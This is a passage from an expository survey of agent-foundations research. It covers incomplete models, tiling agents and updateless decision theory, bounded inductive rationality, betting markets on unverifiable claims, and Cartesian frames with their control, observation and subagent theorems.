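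Kosoy proved that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that the world satisfies. In the example, the forecaster eventually gives a probability near 1 that the two bits of the next pair will match, and likewise for the pair a hundred places later, even if it never learns to predict the first bit of a pair.

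The proof uses gamblers in place of traders. Suppose a sensor reports 0, 1 or 2, and three times in ten it ignores the truth and picks one of the three at random. Each report then has a probability of at least 0.1, and the model puts no other limit on the probabilities. If the forecaster gives "2" a probability of 0.04, a gambler can pay 4 cents for a ticket that returns $1 on a 2. If the model is correct, the ticket is worth at least 10 cents on average, so the gambler can expect to gain at least 6 cents. Kosoy shows that such a bet exists whenever a forecast lies outside the model. She then uses a fixed-point theorem, as Garrabrant and colleagues did, to choose forecasts at which the gamblers as a group make no profit.

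Kosoy borrowed the market construction but left out the logic and the limits on computing time. She also extended it to random observations and to forecasts that cover the whole future. She acknowledged another precedent, from outside MIRI, called defensive forecasting, which used similar ideas to predict one yes-or-no event at a time.

Nine years later, *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) returned to incomplete models. Its example is a predictor that sees an input, such as a picture, and must predict its label. An adversary may choose the inputs, so the predictor should learn the rule for labels without having to predict the inputs. Solomonoff's predictor gives some weight to every computable source of data, but Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that this isn't enough for it to learn rules that hold only at selected places in a sequence.

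The 2026 paper studies a version of the predictor with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. The paper covers rules that set computable upper and lower limits on probabilities. Kosoy had to build a special forecaster for her theorem, but the 2026 paper proves convergence for a general one and bounds its total expected squared error in terms of a description of the limits. Critics of logical induction had asked for roughly this kind of guarantee. However, the guarantee applies to a different predictor and is connected to logical induction through Kosoy's models.

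Kosoy herself took another route. She set out her learning-theoretic agenda in 2018 and updated it in *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* (2023). The agenda aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, including what they can learn to do and how quickly. A theory of forecasting isn't enough for this because actions can be irreversible, which Kosoy calls the problem of traps. An agent can't learn by trial and error to avoid a mistake it can't undo, and working out the best action in advance becomes intractable even with a few simple hypotheses. A logical inductor never faces this problem, since it can post a better price the day after a bad one.

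Kosoy also disagreed with Demski about method, arguing in an online exchange that researchers should first look for properties they can prove an agent has. She objected to using intuitions about intelligence to justify a particular algorithm, including any algorithm that works with logic.

### Agents that trust their successors

Demski stayed closer to the original logical induction work. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) asked when an agent that could rewrite itself would have no reason to do so. They say a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them. They have in mind an AI system with safeguards, which should have no reason to remove those safeguards from itself or its successors.

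Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent does whatever it would have committed to before it learned anything. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you $10, so under most decision theories you should refuse. But before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45, so the updateless agent pays. Because it already acts as its earlier self would have wished, its earlier self has less reason to restrict its later choices.

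Demski and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. None of these proofs uses logical induction. The most realistic version assumes that the agent knows how good its later choice will be, but not what it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They want to replace that assumption with a believable account of an agent with limited computing power, and they start from logical induction to do this.

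Updatelessness doesn't fit easily with logical induction, because an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues would like the agent to use what it learns later whenever that helps. Their example uses a biased coin and some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what you would do after seeing the practice tosses you actually saw, you should use them to estimate the chance *p* of heads, and pay only if 100(1 − *p*) is more than 10*p*, which means *p* is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and pay. Nobody has yet worked out how to apply this to things an agent learns by thinking, because it isn't clear what should count as an observation.

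One answer is to treat the agent's complete list of prices as its observation. But then the agent needs a probability for each list it might have tomorrow, and a sentence that spells out a whole list is far longer than any sentence the market prices today. Sam Eisenstat found a way around this in unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe. He noticed that if a sentence is too long for any trader to have traded it yet, you can give it any price without breaking the criterion. He calls his version Bayesian Logical Induction, and it uses this freedom to impose a rule. The price of φ today must equal the average of its possible prices tomorrow,

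$$P_{n-1}(\phi) = \sum_{Q} P_{n-1}(\text{tomorrow's price list is } Q)\; Q[\phi],$$

where *Q*[φ] is the price of φ on list *Q*.

Suppose φ costs 0.70 today and only two price lists are possible tomorrow, one with φ at 0.80 and the other with φ at 0.50. The market must then give the lists probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If φ does go to 0.80, the change is an ordinary Bayesian update on learning which list is correct. This only partly answers the complaint that nobody could explain the individual steps of the original algorithm, because a market that gives probability 1 to tomorrow's prices equalling today's also satisfies the rule, and any change in its prices is then an event of probability zero.

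Updateless agents also need sensible beliefs about what would follow from each action. In 2023 Demski and Martín Soto added conditions to logical induction that made a version of updateless decision theory possible, but Demski and colleagues admit it was "not a very good one" and gave no theorem about tiling. Their newer proposal combines Eisenstat's rule with further conditions. For example, an agent that believes a general law should also believe its instances, even when the sentences stating them are very long. They conjecture that some such combination will work. Demski's programme relies on logical induction more directly than any other, but the theorem that would justify it has not yet been proved.

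### From prices to choices

In 2017 Garrabrant wrote that a major obstacle to making decisions with a logical inductor was the lack of sensible estimates for actions the agent isn't going to take. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Demski of MIRI developed a theory of choice that doesn't use those estimates. They presented it at the same conference series where Garrabrant and colleagues had presented the short version of their logical induction paper in 2017.

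They begin with a choice between two options. Option A pays 50 cents for certain. Option B pays $1 if the agent's program chooses A, and nothing otherwise. If the agent knew what both options were worth, it would also know which one it was about to take, and the other would pay more. So no agent can both know everything relevant to this problem and choose optimally.

Oesterheld and colleagues ask instead what an agent should learn over an endless series of decisions. In each round, the agent picks an option and estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1. A hypothesis is a rule, usually one that a computer can run quickly, that recommends an option and names a reward, called its promise. The agent's own estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. And if the agent keeps rejecting a hypothesis that promises more than its own estimate, it must have evidence against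 it. It gets this evidence by testing the hypothesis, which means taking the recommended option. If *M* is the set of rounds in which it does so, the hypothesis's record after *T* rounds is

$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} \big(r_t - h_t\big),$$

where *r* is the reward the agent received and *h* the promise. If the agent rejects the hypothesis infinitely often, the record must fall towards minus infinity.

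The hypothesis "take A and expect 0.50" is always correct, so its record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least 0.50. Since its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, it must earn at least 0.50 on average, which it can do only by taking A in almost every round. It never needs to know what reward B would have given. The same argument covers Emmy's two bills if she faces the choice repeatedly, because the hypothesis "take the ten and expect ten" is also always correct.

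To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction among the hypotheses in every round. The highest bid determines the agent's choice and estimate. The winning hypothesis pays the amount it promised and collects the actual reward, so one that promises 0.80 and brings in 0.50 loses 0.30. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns. Each also gets a small allowance every round, in their example 1/(*n* · *i*²) for hypothesis *i* in round *n*. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit over time, so even a bankrupt one can eventually bid again, but the combined allowance for all hypotheses in a single round shrinks towards zero.

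The allowances also limit the agent's errors. After 1,000 rounds, all the hypotheses together have received about 12.3, and the agent's total overestimate can't be larger than that. By then, its average overestimate is therefore guaranteed to be at most about 0.012 per round. But a good hypothesis can wait a very long time for its turn. After 1,000 rounds, hypothesis number 10 has received only about 0.075. Unless it has already won some rounds with low bids, it can't bid 0.50 until roughly round 3 × 10²¹. As with the traders in logical induction, the order of the list matters a lot.

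Running the auction takes much less computation than finding a logical inductor's prices. The agent needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses it considers, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, outside trivial cases, it can't run in the same amount of time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) had listed two gaps in logical induction. It puts no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do, and it gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task needs. Oesterheld and colleagues' two results fill a small part of both gaps, though for choices instead of probabilities.

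Two of these agents can also play a game against each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 0.7, mutual defection gives each 0.3, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other player gets nothing. A player who defects is then sure of at least 0.3. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than 0.3, some pair of their agents settles arbitrarily close to it. Steady cooperation is one such pattern, even though the agents care only about the current round. Standard methods that minimise regret, by contrast, always end in defection. The theorem also allows pairs that defect almost all the time, so it shows that cooperation is compatible with this kind of rationality but gives no reason to expect it.

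Oesterheld and colleagues say that logical induction partly inspired their work. Their agents face a test much like the one for logical inductors, in that they can't forever ignore a rule that reliably offers more. The auction has budgets like those of logical induction's traders, but it doesn't use fixed-point prices or a theorem prover. The researchers leave open whether some stronger version of their criterion would also make the agent's beliefs coherent, as logical induction does. They also conjecture that a logical inductor with some added randomness could serve as the basis for one of their agents.

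### Betting on claims that nothing will settle

Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir and Long Tran-Thanh, computer scientists at the University of Warwick, kept logical induction's mathematical sentences but removed its theorem prover. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) starts from a practical difficulty with prediction markets. A market can take bets on "Bob will die", because events will show it if it is true, and on "Bob is immortal", because events will show it if it is false. But checking pairs of primes one at a time will never confirm or refute the claim that for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes, which are primes two apart, such as 101 and 103. A market could pay out when someone finds a proof, but then people would be betting on whether the claim is provable rather than whether it is true.

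Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call logical induction the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty, but they also criticize it. The market takes its theorems from a fixed set of axioms, so it can't explain why anyone should believe those axioms. They would like the explanation to be that traders who rely on the axioms make money. They also complain that logical induction places no constraint on how the price of "5 has this property" relates to the price of "some number has this property". This is overstated, because the first sentence implies the second, so the first's limiting price can't be higher than the second's. But they are right that the price of "some number has this property" may stay above anything its instances would justify.

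In their alternative, each share entitles its holder to play a game adapted from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. If you hold a share in the twin prime claim, your opponent names a number, say 100, and you must reply with a larger pair of twin primes. If you say 101 and 103, a quick calculation shows that both are prime, and your share pays $1. For a claim that begins "there is a number such that", you would move first. The players may name several numbers at once. The price of the share is what traders will pay to play the game.

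As in logical induction, the traders are fast programs with limited budgets, and none can make unlimited money. But each trader states its demand for one sentence at a time, so finding the price is easy and doesn't require Brouwer's theorem. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh argue that the price of a claim goes to 1 if some program can win as its holder against every other program, and to 0 if some program can win as the opponent. If there are infinitely many twin primes, a program that searches for the next pair always wins. The price would then go to 1 even if no accepted axioms prove the conjecture, whereas in a logical inductor the price of an unprovable claim stays below 1 forever.

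The proof seems to need a further condition. Players may pass while they compute, and the rules set no deadline, so an opponent who never names a number can keep your share from ever paying the money that was supposed to push the price up. A standard result in computability theory is also a general obstacle, since it implies that no computable series of prices can go to 1 for every true claim of the form "for every number there is another such that" and to 0 for every false one. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove a similar limit, but only for more complicated claims.

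Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest that real prediction markets could use their design for statistical questions, such as what the results of an experiment would converge to if people repeated it forever. An ordinary exchange that matches buyers with sellers could run it. They warn that one side's moves may take more computation than the other's, which would distort the price, and propose a separate market for the programs that make the moves. They present their design as an alternative to logical induction. Like Kosoy, they kept the competition among programs but changed what the programs bet on.

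### Outside readers

In February 2018 Adrià Garriga Alonso, of the University of Cambridge, gave a 90-minute seminar in its engineering department on the work of Garrabrant and colleagues. He introduced it with the twin prime conjecture and P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Nobody has proved either, but related theorems provide evidence for both. He asked how strongly we should believe such conjectures on that evidence.

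The assessment with the largest practical consequences had come a few months earlier, when "a very positive review" of logical induction helped MIRI win a larger grant from Open Philanthropy, which funds work on risks from advanced AI. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had recommended $500,000 for MIRI despite strong reservations about its research. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) recommended another $3.75 million over three years, and Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) dates the award to October. Open Philanthropy wrote that the decision was largely the result of the review and of its having made more grants in AI safety by then, which meant a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

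The reviewer was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy said the researcher was generally regarded as outstanding in the field. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with similar qualifications who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work. It didn't name the reviewer or give the reviewer's arguments, so readers can't tell whether the reviewer was praising the mathematics, its relevance to AI safety, or both.

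The review did not persuade Open Philanthropy's other advisers either. On balance, their opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy "skeptical of the value of MIRI's research". But it now saw a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, given how different it was from other work on AI safety. It added that it would not generally make a comparable grant to any lab because of one such review, and that MIRI's thoughtfulness and history in the area had also influenced its decision. It intended the new grant to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget.

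## What is a Cartesian frame, and what does it say about agents?

A Cartesian frame divides a world into an agent, which has options to choose from, and an environment, which covers everything else that could affect the outcome. Maximizing expected utility requires a list of possible actions, and most of decision theory is about how to choose from such a list. Garrabrant wanted a theory of the lists themselves, which would describe what an agent could do rather than what it will or should do.

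Garrabrant published the theory as a series of twelve online posts, starting in October 2020. The introductory page, *Cartesian Frames*, describes frames as a way to add a first-person perspective to a set of possible worlds. The slides for a talk that October, also titled *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), list Hutter's model of agents, Judea Pearl's theory of causes, and game theory as influences. A year later, a paper with the same title (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presented part of the theory to philosophers. Garrabrant's coauthors, Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild, worked in the department of logic and philosophy of science at the University of California, Irvine.

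The theory addresses one part of Emmy's situation: nothing in her world marks where she ends and the rest begins. Like AIXI, a frame draws a sharp line between agent and environment. But the line is part of the description, so another frame can draw it elsewhere in the same world.

### One world, many frames

Let *W* be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over *W* is a triple

$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W,$$

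where *A* is the set of the agent's options, *E* is the set of the environment's options, and *a* · *e* is the world that results from option *a* in environment *e*. If the sets are finite, you can write the frame as a table with a row for each option of the agent, a column for each option of the environment, and a possible world in each cell.

Garrabrant used the example of an agent who may take an umbrella on a day that may bring rain or sun. There are four possible worlds, one for each combination of umbrella or no umbrella with rain or sun. An agent who has to decide without knowing the weather has two options, so its table has two rows and two columns. An agent who knows the weather also has two conditional options:

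| Agent's option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave the umbrella | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Take it only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Take it only if it is sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

Each option here is a whole policy, so the frame needs no separate step at which information arrives. The frame also doesn't mark the first two rows as more basic than the others. Someone could equally well treat "match the weather" and "do the opposite" as the basic choices, and always taking the umbrella as a complicated mixture of them.

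The same four worlds allow many other frames. A powerless bystander has a table with one row and four columns, since the environment determines both the weather and the umbrella. An all-powerful agent has four rows and one column. You can also swap a table's rows and columns, which makes the weather the agent and the person with the umbrella its environment. The theory treats agent and environment symmetrically, so every definition about agents has a counterpart for environments.

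### What an agent can ensure, prevent and control

A property of the world, such as "the agent has an umbrella", is the set *S* of worlds in *W* where it holds. The agent can ensure *S* if some row of the table lies entirely inside *S*, because that option brings about *S* whatever the environment does. It can prevent *S* if some row lies entirely outside *S*. The agent controls *S* if it can do both.

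Four worlds give 16 possible properties. The agent who doesn't know the weather can ensure seven of them and controls only two, having an umbrella and not having one. The agent who knows the weather can ensure nine and controls four. The two additional properties are "the umbrella matches the weather" and its opposite.

Both agents can ensure that they stay dry by taking the umbrella, because the only world in which they get wet is the one with rain and no umbrella. But neither can control whether they stay dry, because no option guarantees getting wet if the sun may shine.

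These definitions replace the outputs of a standard agent model. In such a model, the modeler has to decide whether a person's output is the movement of their fingers or the words that appear on the screen. In a frame, both are properties that the person can or can't ensure. An agent that can ensure one property can also ensure every property that follows from it.

### What an agent can observe

AIXI receives its observations through a fixed channel. A frame has no such channel, so Garrabrant defined observation by what the agent can do with the information. Roughly, an agent can observe whether *S* holds if it can follow any policy of the form "if *S*, act like this; if not, act like that". More exactly, for every pair of options *a*₀ and *a*₁ there must be an option *a* such that, in every environment *e*,

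$$a\cdot e \in S \;\Rightarrow\; a\cdot e = a_0\cdot e, \qquad\quad a\cdot e \notin S \;\Rightarrow\; a\cdot e = a_1\cdot e.$$

The informed agent passes this test for rain. Each row of its table pairs one of two rain outcomes with one of two sun outcomes, and all four combinations appear. So for any two rows, some row matches the first in the rain and the second in the sun. The uninformed agent fails because it has no row with an umbrella in the rain and none in the sun.

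Suppose the informed agent loses only the option of taking the umbrella when it is sunny and leaving it behind when it rains. It can still take the umbrella exactly when it rains, which most people would accept as evidence that it knows the weather. But the definition is strict enough that the agent can't observe rain, because it lacks one conditional policy.

What an agent can observe also depends on how much it can do. The bystander can observe all 16 properties because it has only one option, so any policy that makes its choice depend on a property just tells it to take that option. The all-powerful agent controls 14 properties, all but the impossible one and the inevitable one, and can observe only those two. It sounds wrong to say that a helpless bystander sees everything and an all-powerful agent sees nothing. Garrabrant acknowledged this and replied that in a theory about choices,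 the closest thing to an input is whatever the agent can make its choices depend on. That answer is consistent, but it means "observable" has much less to do with perception than the word suggests.

Another of Garrabrant's examples adds a third environment to the informed agent's table, in which a meteor strikes and the agent never exists. All four rows give the same world in that column. The agent now controls nothing, since it can't prevent a meteor strike and can't guarantee an umbrella in a world where it doesn't exist. It can still ensure the weaker property "either the meteor strikes or I have an umbrella". It can also "observe" the meteor, because the column's entries are identical, which makes every policy that conditions on the meteor trivially available. Assuming that the meteor doesn't strike, which means deleting the column, restores ordinary control.

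### Why an agent can't control what it observes

The first substantial theorem is that no property is both controllable and observable, as long as the environment has at least one option. To see why, suppose an agent could both control and observe whether it has an umbrella.

1. Pick any column of the table, meaning any state of the environment.
2. Since the agent controls the property, one row always gives an umbrella and another never does. In the chosen column, the first row has an umbrella and the second doesn't.
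3. Since the agent observes the property, it must have an option for the policy "if I have an umbrella, act as in the row that never gives one; if I don't, act as in the row that always does".
4. Suppose this option gives an umbrella in the chosen column. Then its outcome must be the same as in the row without one. This is a contradiction.
5. Suppose it doesn't give an umbrella. Then its outcome must be the same as in the row with one, which is also a contradiction.

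So the option has no possible outcome, and no agent can have it. The same argument works for any other property. An empty environment is an exception only because a table with no columns automatically satisfies every condition on its columns.

The proof uses only two cells from one column, so it gives a quick test. If an agent can observe *S*, every column must lie entirely inside *S* or entirely outside it, so the agent's choice doesn't affect whether *S* holds. Passing this test doesn't guarantee that the agent can observe *S*. Rain passes it in the uninformed agent's table, but the agent can't respond to rain. The test also implies that an agent can both ensure and observe a property only if the property holds in every cell.

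Garrabrant compared controllables to outputs and observables to inputs. Most models of agents assume that the two are separate, but in Cartesian frames this is a theorem. The separation also suggests an order in time, since whatever an agent can observe must be settled before the things it controls.

Frames have no built-in notion of time, but they can represent an agent that learns over time. Suppose someone chooses boots or sandals in the evening, sees the weather the next morning, and then decides whether to take an umbrella. In a single frame for both days, the person can't observe rain, because the choice of shoes can't depend on it. You can then move the choice of shoes into the environment, which Garrabrant calls externalizing. The new frame describes the person in the morning, when they no longer control their shoes but can observe the weather. Repeating this for each decision gives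 a sequence of frames in which the agent loses control and gains information.

### How to compare two frames

To compare agents, the theory uses a kind of translation called a morphism. Take two frames over the same worlds, *C* = (*A*, *E*, ·) and *D* = (*B*, *F*, ⋆). A morphism from *C* to *D* is a pair of functions, *g* from *A* to *B* and *h* from *F* to *E*, that satisfies

$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f \qquad \text{for all } a \in A,\ f \in F.$$

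The function *g* translates the options of *C*'s agent into options for *D*'s agent, and *h* translates *D*'s environments into *C*'s. The equation requires both routes to lead to the same world. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* describes a morphism as an interface that lets the first agent play the second agent's game while still seeming to play its own. It also treats a morphism from *C* to *D* as a sign that *D*'s agent is at least as strong as *C*'s.

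There is a morphism from the uninformed umbrella agent to the informed one. It maps "take" to "take", "leave" to "leave", and each kind of weather to itself, and the equation holds in all four cases. There is no morphism in the other direction, because the uninformed agent has no counterpart to "take it only if it rains", which would have to give an umbrella in the rain and none in the sun.

Two frames can look different and still offer the same choices. If the four worlds don't record which hand holds the umbrella, "take it in the left hand" and "take it in the right hand" give identical rows. Garrabrant and colleagues delete duplicate rows and columns. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if their remaining tables are the same apart from the names of the rows and columns. *Biextensional Equivalence* says the purpose is to classify frames by how their agents and environments affect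 the possible worlds.

Which rows and columns count as duplicates depends on how much detail the worlds contain. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, an agent either asks for chocolate or doesn't. There may be only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate, which makes four columns. The worlds record which snack the agent ends up with. Now suppose they record only how much the agent enjoys it, with 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. The table becomes

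$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 3 & 3 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \;\simeq\; \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The kind of fruit no longer matters, so two of the columns disappear. Garrabrant and colleagues hope this will help with a problem raised by the statistician Leonard Savage. People decide using simplified pictures of the world, and the best act in a simple picture may not be the best in a more detailed one. Frames give a precise way to move between the two pictures, but the paper doesn't give a condition under which the best act stays the same.

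### Subagents

In *Embedded Agency*, a subagent might be something an agent built, with its own goal that could conflict with its maker's. The theory of Cartesian frames doesn't give agents goals. It defines "subagent" as a relationship between two frames over the same worlds, and this relationship depends only on which options lead to which worlds.

The formal definition uses a special frame, written ⊥, whose agent simply chooses a world. Its options are the members of *W*, and its environment has a single option that changes nothing. As *Cartesian frames definitions* states it, *C* is a subagent of *D* if for every morphism φ from *C* to ⊥ there are morphisms φ₀ from *C* to *D* and φ₁ from *D* to ⊥ such that

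$$\phi = \phi_1 \circ \phi_0.$$

Mathematicians say that φ factors through *D*.

A morphism from *C* to ⊥ is just a column of *C*'s table. Once you fix the environment, each of the agent's options leads to one world, which is the same as letting the agent choose among those worlds. So under the definition, *C* affects the world through *D*. In every environment of *C*, you can reproduce the effect of *C*'s choice by translating it into one of *D*'s options and seeing what that option does in one of *D*'s environments.

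For example, suppose Ana and Ben are going out together. Ana decides whether to bring an umbrella, Ben decides whether to bring a raincoat, and the weather may be rainy or sunny, so there are eight possible worlds. As a team they have four options and face two environments. Ana on her own has two options and faces four environments, because Ben's decision is now part of her environment. In one column of her table, Ben brings the coat and it rains. If you translate her "umbrella" into the team's "umbrella and coat", and her "no umbrella" into "coat only", the team's rain column gives the same worlds. The same works for her other three columns, so Ana is a subagent of the team.

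The definition also covers an agent that has given up an option. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a driver choosing between two roads. The seaside road is worth 1 to her in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, and the highway is always worth 5. She then discovers a country road that is always worth 6. If she commits to never taking it, she is left with her original two rows, and this restricted driver is a subagent of the one who could take any of the three roads. The country road is always better than the highway, so the commitment is a bad idea, but the definition doesn't depend on whether a commitment is good.

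Garrabrant and colleagues call the restricted driver an additive subagent, because adding the missing options restores the original agent. Ana is a multiplicative subagent, because the team's options are all the pairs of her options and Ben's. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent combines the two kinds. If *C* is a subagent of *D*, you can always restrict *D* to some of its options so that *C* is a member of the resulting team. For instance, if Ben always leaves his coat at home, Ana is a member of a team that has given up two of its four options.

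The subagent relationship is transitive. In a corporation, a personal assistant who is a subagent of the sales department is also a subagent of the company, though not of the finance department. A subagent isn't necessarily a smaller part, because every agent is a subagent of itself, and two agents that aren't equivalent can be subagents of each other. In one of Garrabrant's examples, Alice can choose cake, choose pie, or let Bob decide. She is a subagent of the team she forms with Bob, which chooses cake or pie. If Alice commits to never letting Bob decide, she also chooses between cake and pie, so the team is equivalent to a restricted version of Alice and is therefore a subagent of her.

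Garrabrant and colleagues suggest using subagents to study whether rational people can form an irrational group. They contrast this with work that counts a group as rational if all its members do well, and so gives the group no options of its own. In a frame, the group has options, and you could ask whether both the group and its members maximise expected utility. They don't carry out such a study.

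### What was already known

Garrabrant and colleagues write that Cartesian frames "are exactly Chu spaces". A Chu space is a table with entries from a fixed set, and mathematicians have used such tables to represent many kinds of structure. The definitions of a frame and a morphism, and the operation of swapping a table's rows and columns, all come from this older theory. By 1979, Michael Barr had systematically studied the kind of category that Chu spaces form. The theory also has close ties to linear logic, which treats premises as resources that an argument uses up.

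Garrabrant could therefore use existing operations and ask what they meant for agents. One is the product. Suppose one agent faces certain rain and another faces certain sun, and each can take the umbrella or leave it. Each agent's frame is a table with two rows and one column. In the product of the two frames, the agent picks an option for each case and the environment picks which case arises, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 rows and 1 + 1 = 2 columns. Garrabrant showed that this is the table of an agent who knows the weather. The product also gives a second definition of observation, in which an agent can observe *S* when its frame is equivalent to the product of two frames, one where *S* always holds and one where it never does.

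The interpretation and the questions it raised were new. Reading the rows as free choices lets us define control and observation, and ask when one agent is part of another. Garrabrant and colleagues single out their treatment of how different agents' actions fit together as novel. Most of the proofs are short and need little beyond the definitions. The theory's value therefore depends mainly on whether these definitions capture something useful about agents, which we can't determine from the mathematics.

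### Free choice and physical law

The main objection is that a frame assumes from the start that the agent can choose freely among its options. If the world follows deterministic laws, its starting state allows only one future, so all but one cell of the table describe things that never happen. The framework therefore doesn't apply directly to a world described by its physical laws, and it can't explain how such a world comes to contain choices.

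Garrabrant deliberately made free choice the basic building block, and he described a frame as a perspective that someone lays over the world. It shows how agency looks to someone who is deciding. On this view, the split between agent and environment is a simplification that is useful in some settings and misleading in others. He hoped that defining inputs, outputs and time in terms of this split would make them less sensitive to exactly where it is drawn. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that philosophers have long assumed free choice too. Richard Jeffrey, for example, defined an act as a proposition that an agent has the power to make true if he pleases.

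This answers the objection that the theory gets physics wrong, but it doesn't solve Emmy's hardest problem. Her frame for the choice between two bills has two rows and one column, with five dollars in one cell and ten in the other. Whoever writes down the frame has already filled in both cells, so it can't help her work out what belongs in the cell for the bill she won't take.

What an agent can observe also depends on how much detail the worlds include. Suppose they record everything, including the state of the agent's brain. Then "always take the umbrella" and "take it only if it rains" lead to different worlds even on a rainy day, because the agent followed a different policy. If every combination of choice and environment gives a distinct world, no two rows match in any column. An agent with more than one option can then observe only propositions that are true in every cell or false in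 every cell. So an agent in a frame can observe the weather only if the description of the worlds leaves out some facts about the agent.

### What a frame leaves out

A frame has no probabilities, so an unlikely column counts as much as a likely one. Adding the meteor column to the umbrella table removes all of the agent's control, even if the chance of a strike is one in a billion. Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding a probability measure over environments to future work. Such a measure would make it possible to say that an agent maximises expected utility.

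The framework also lacks preferences, although Garrabrant and colleagues expect these to be easier to add. The driver's table has numbers for its worlds, but nothing in the theory makes 7 better for her than 1. Without preferences, the framework can't describe a conflict of aims between a team and its members. Garrabrant and colleagues ask which members it matters most to keep aligned with the group, but answering that would first require adding goals to the theory.

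The framework has no test for which things are agents. Any function from pairs of options to worlds counts as a frame, including one that treats the weather as an agent choosing between rain and sun. You can use a frame to work out what a person, a company or a program can control and observe, but only after you've decided to treat it as an agent and specified its options. So a frame won't help you find the agents in a physical system or a trained neural network.

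## Who took up Cartesian frames and finite factored sets?

In the year after Garrabrant posted the theory of Cartesian frames, other people rewrote it for philosophers, checked its proofs by computer and translated it into another formalism. Finite factored sets led to a longer line of work, much of it by Matthias Mayer, who wrote his bachelor's and master's theses on them. The most ambitious paper in that line, *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Mayer and colleagues, December 2024), proposes an alternative to causal graphs, the diagrams of variables and arrows that Judea Pearl's theory uses to represent causes.

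### Cartesian frames among philosophers and proof checkers

Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild, the two philosophers from Irvine, did most of the rewriting for the 2021 paper on Cartesian frames. They added a list of philosophical problems the theory might help with.

Garrabrant and colleagues suggest applying Cartesian frames to social choice and the evolution of language. In social choice, Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining individual preferences into a group preference can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem assumes that the individuals and the group rank the same alternatives, but in a frame a group can have options that none of its members has, like the umbrella-and-coat option that belongs to Ana and Ben's team but to neither of them alone. Some philosophers study the evolution of language with models in which simple signalling agents combine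 into more capable ones. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that frames could describe exactly how the agents combine, and might justify treating a community of learners as a single learner. They don't work through either problem, but wrote that they were "confident that readers will see the utility of the framework for themselves".

Ramana Kumar formalised Cartesian frames in HOL, a system of logic in which a computer can check every step of a proof. His work was public by the time of Garrabrant's 2021 talk on finite factored sets, where Kumar told others in the audience that he was formalising that theory too. Another reader used Avalog, an experimental theorem prover, to encode an example from the original posts. Stuart Armstrong translated Cartesian frames into his own formalism, generalised models.

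### The first readers of finite factored sets

Garrabrant introduced finite factored sets in 2021 as a way to infer what comes before what, without a list of variables chosen in advance. A finite factored set treats a finite set of worlds as a product of independent factors, just as size and parity together pick out one of the numbers from 0 to 3. The history of a question is the smallest set of factors that determines its answer. Two questions are orthogonal if their histories share no factor, and one comes before another if its history is part of the other's.

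The Alignment Forum lists 15 posts under the tag for finite factored sets. Garrabrant wrote seven, Daniel Filan, the podcast host, wrote three, and five other people wrote one each. Eleven of the 15 date from 2021, and *Counterfactability* is the only one by Garrabrant from a later year. The list lacks Mayer's later posts on infinite sets, but it gives a fair idea of how many people were writing about the subject on the forum.

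Several of these posts are introductions. Filan worked through two examples of conditional orthogonality (orthogonality between two questions once you know the answer to a third), Thomas Kehrenberg explored some toy cases, and Rohin Shah summarised the theory in his newsletter. Magdalena Wache's *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures*, which explains the definitions with diagrams, has a score of 56 on the forum, compared with 54 for Garrabrant's main post.

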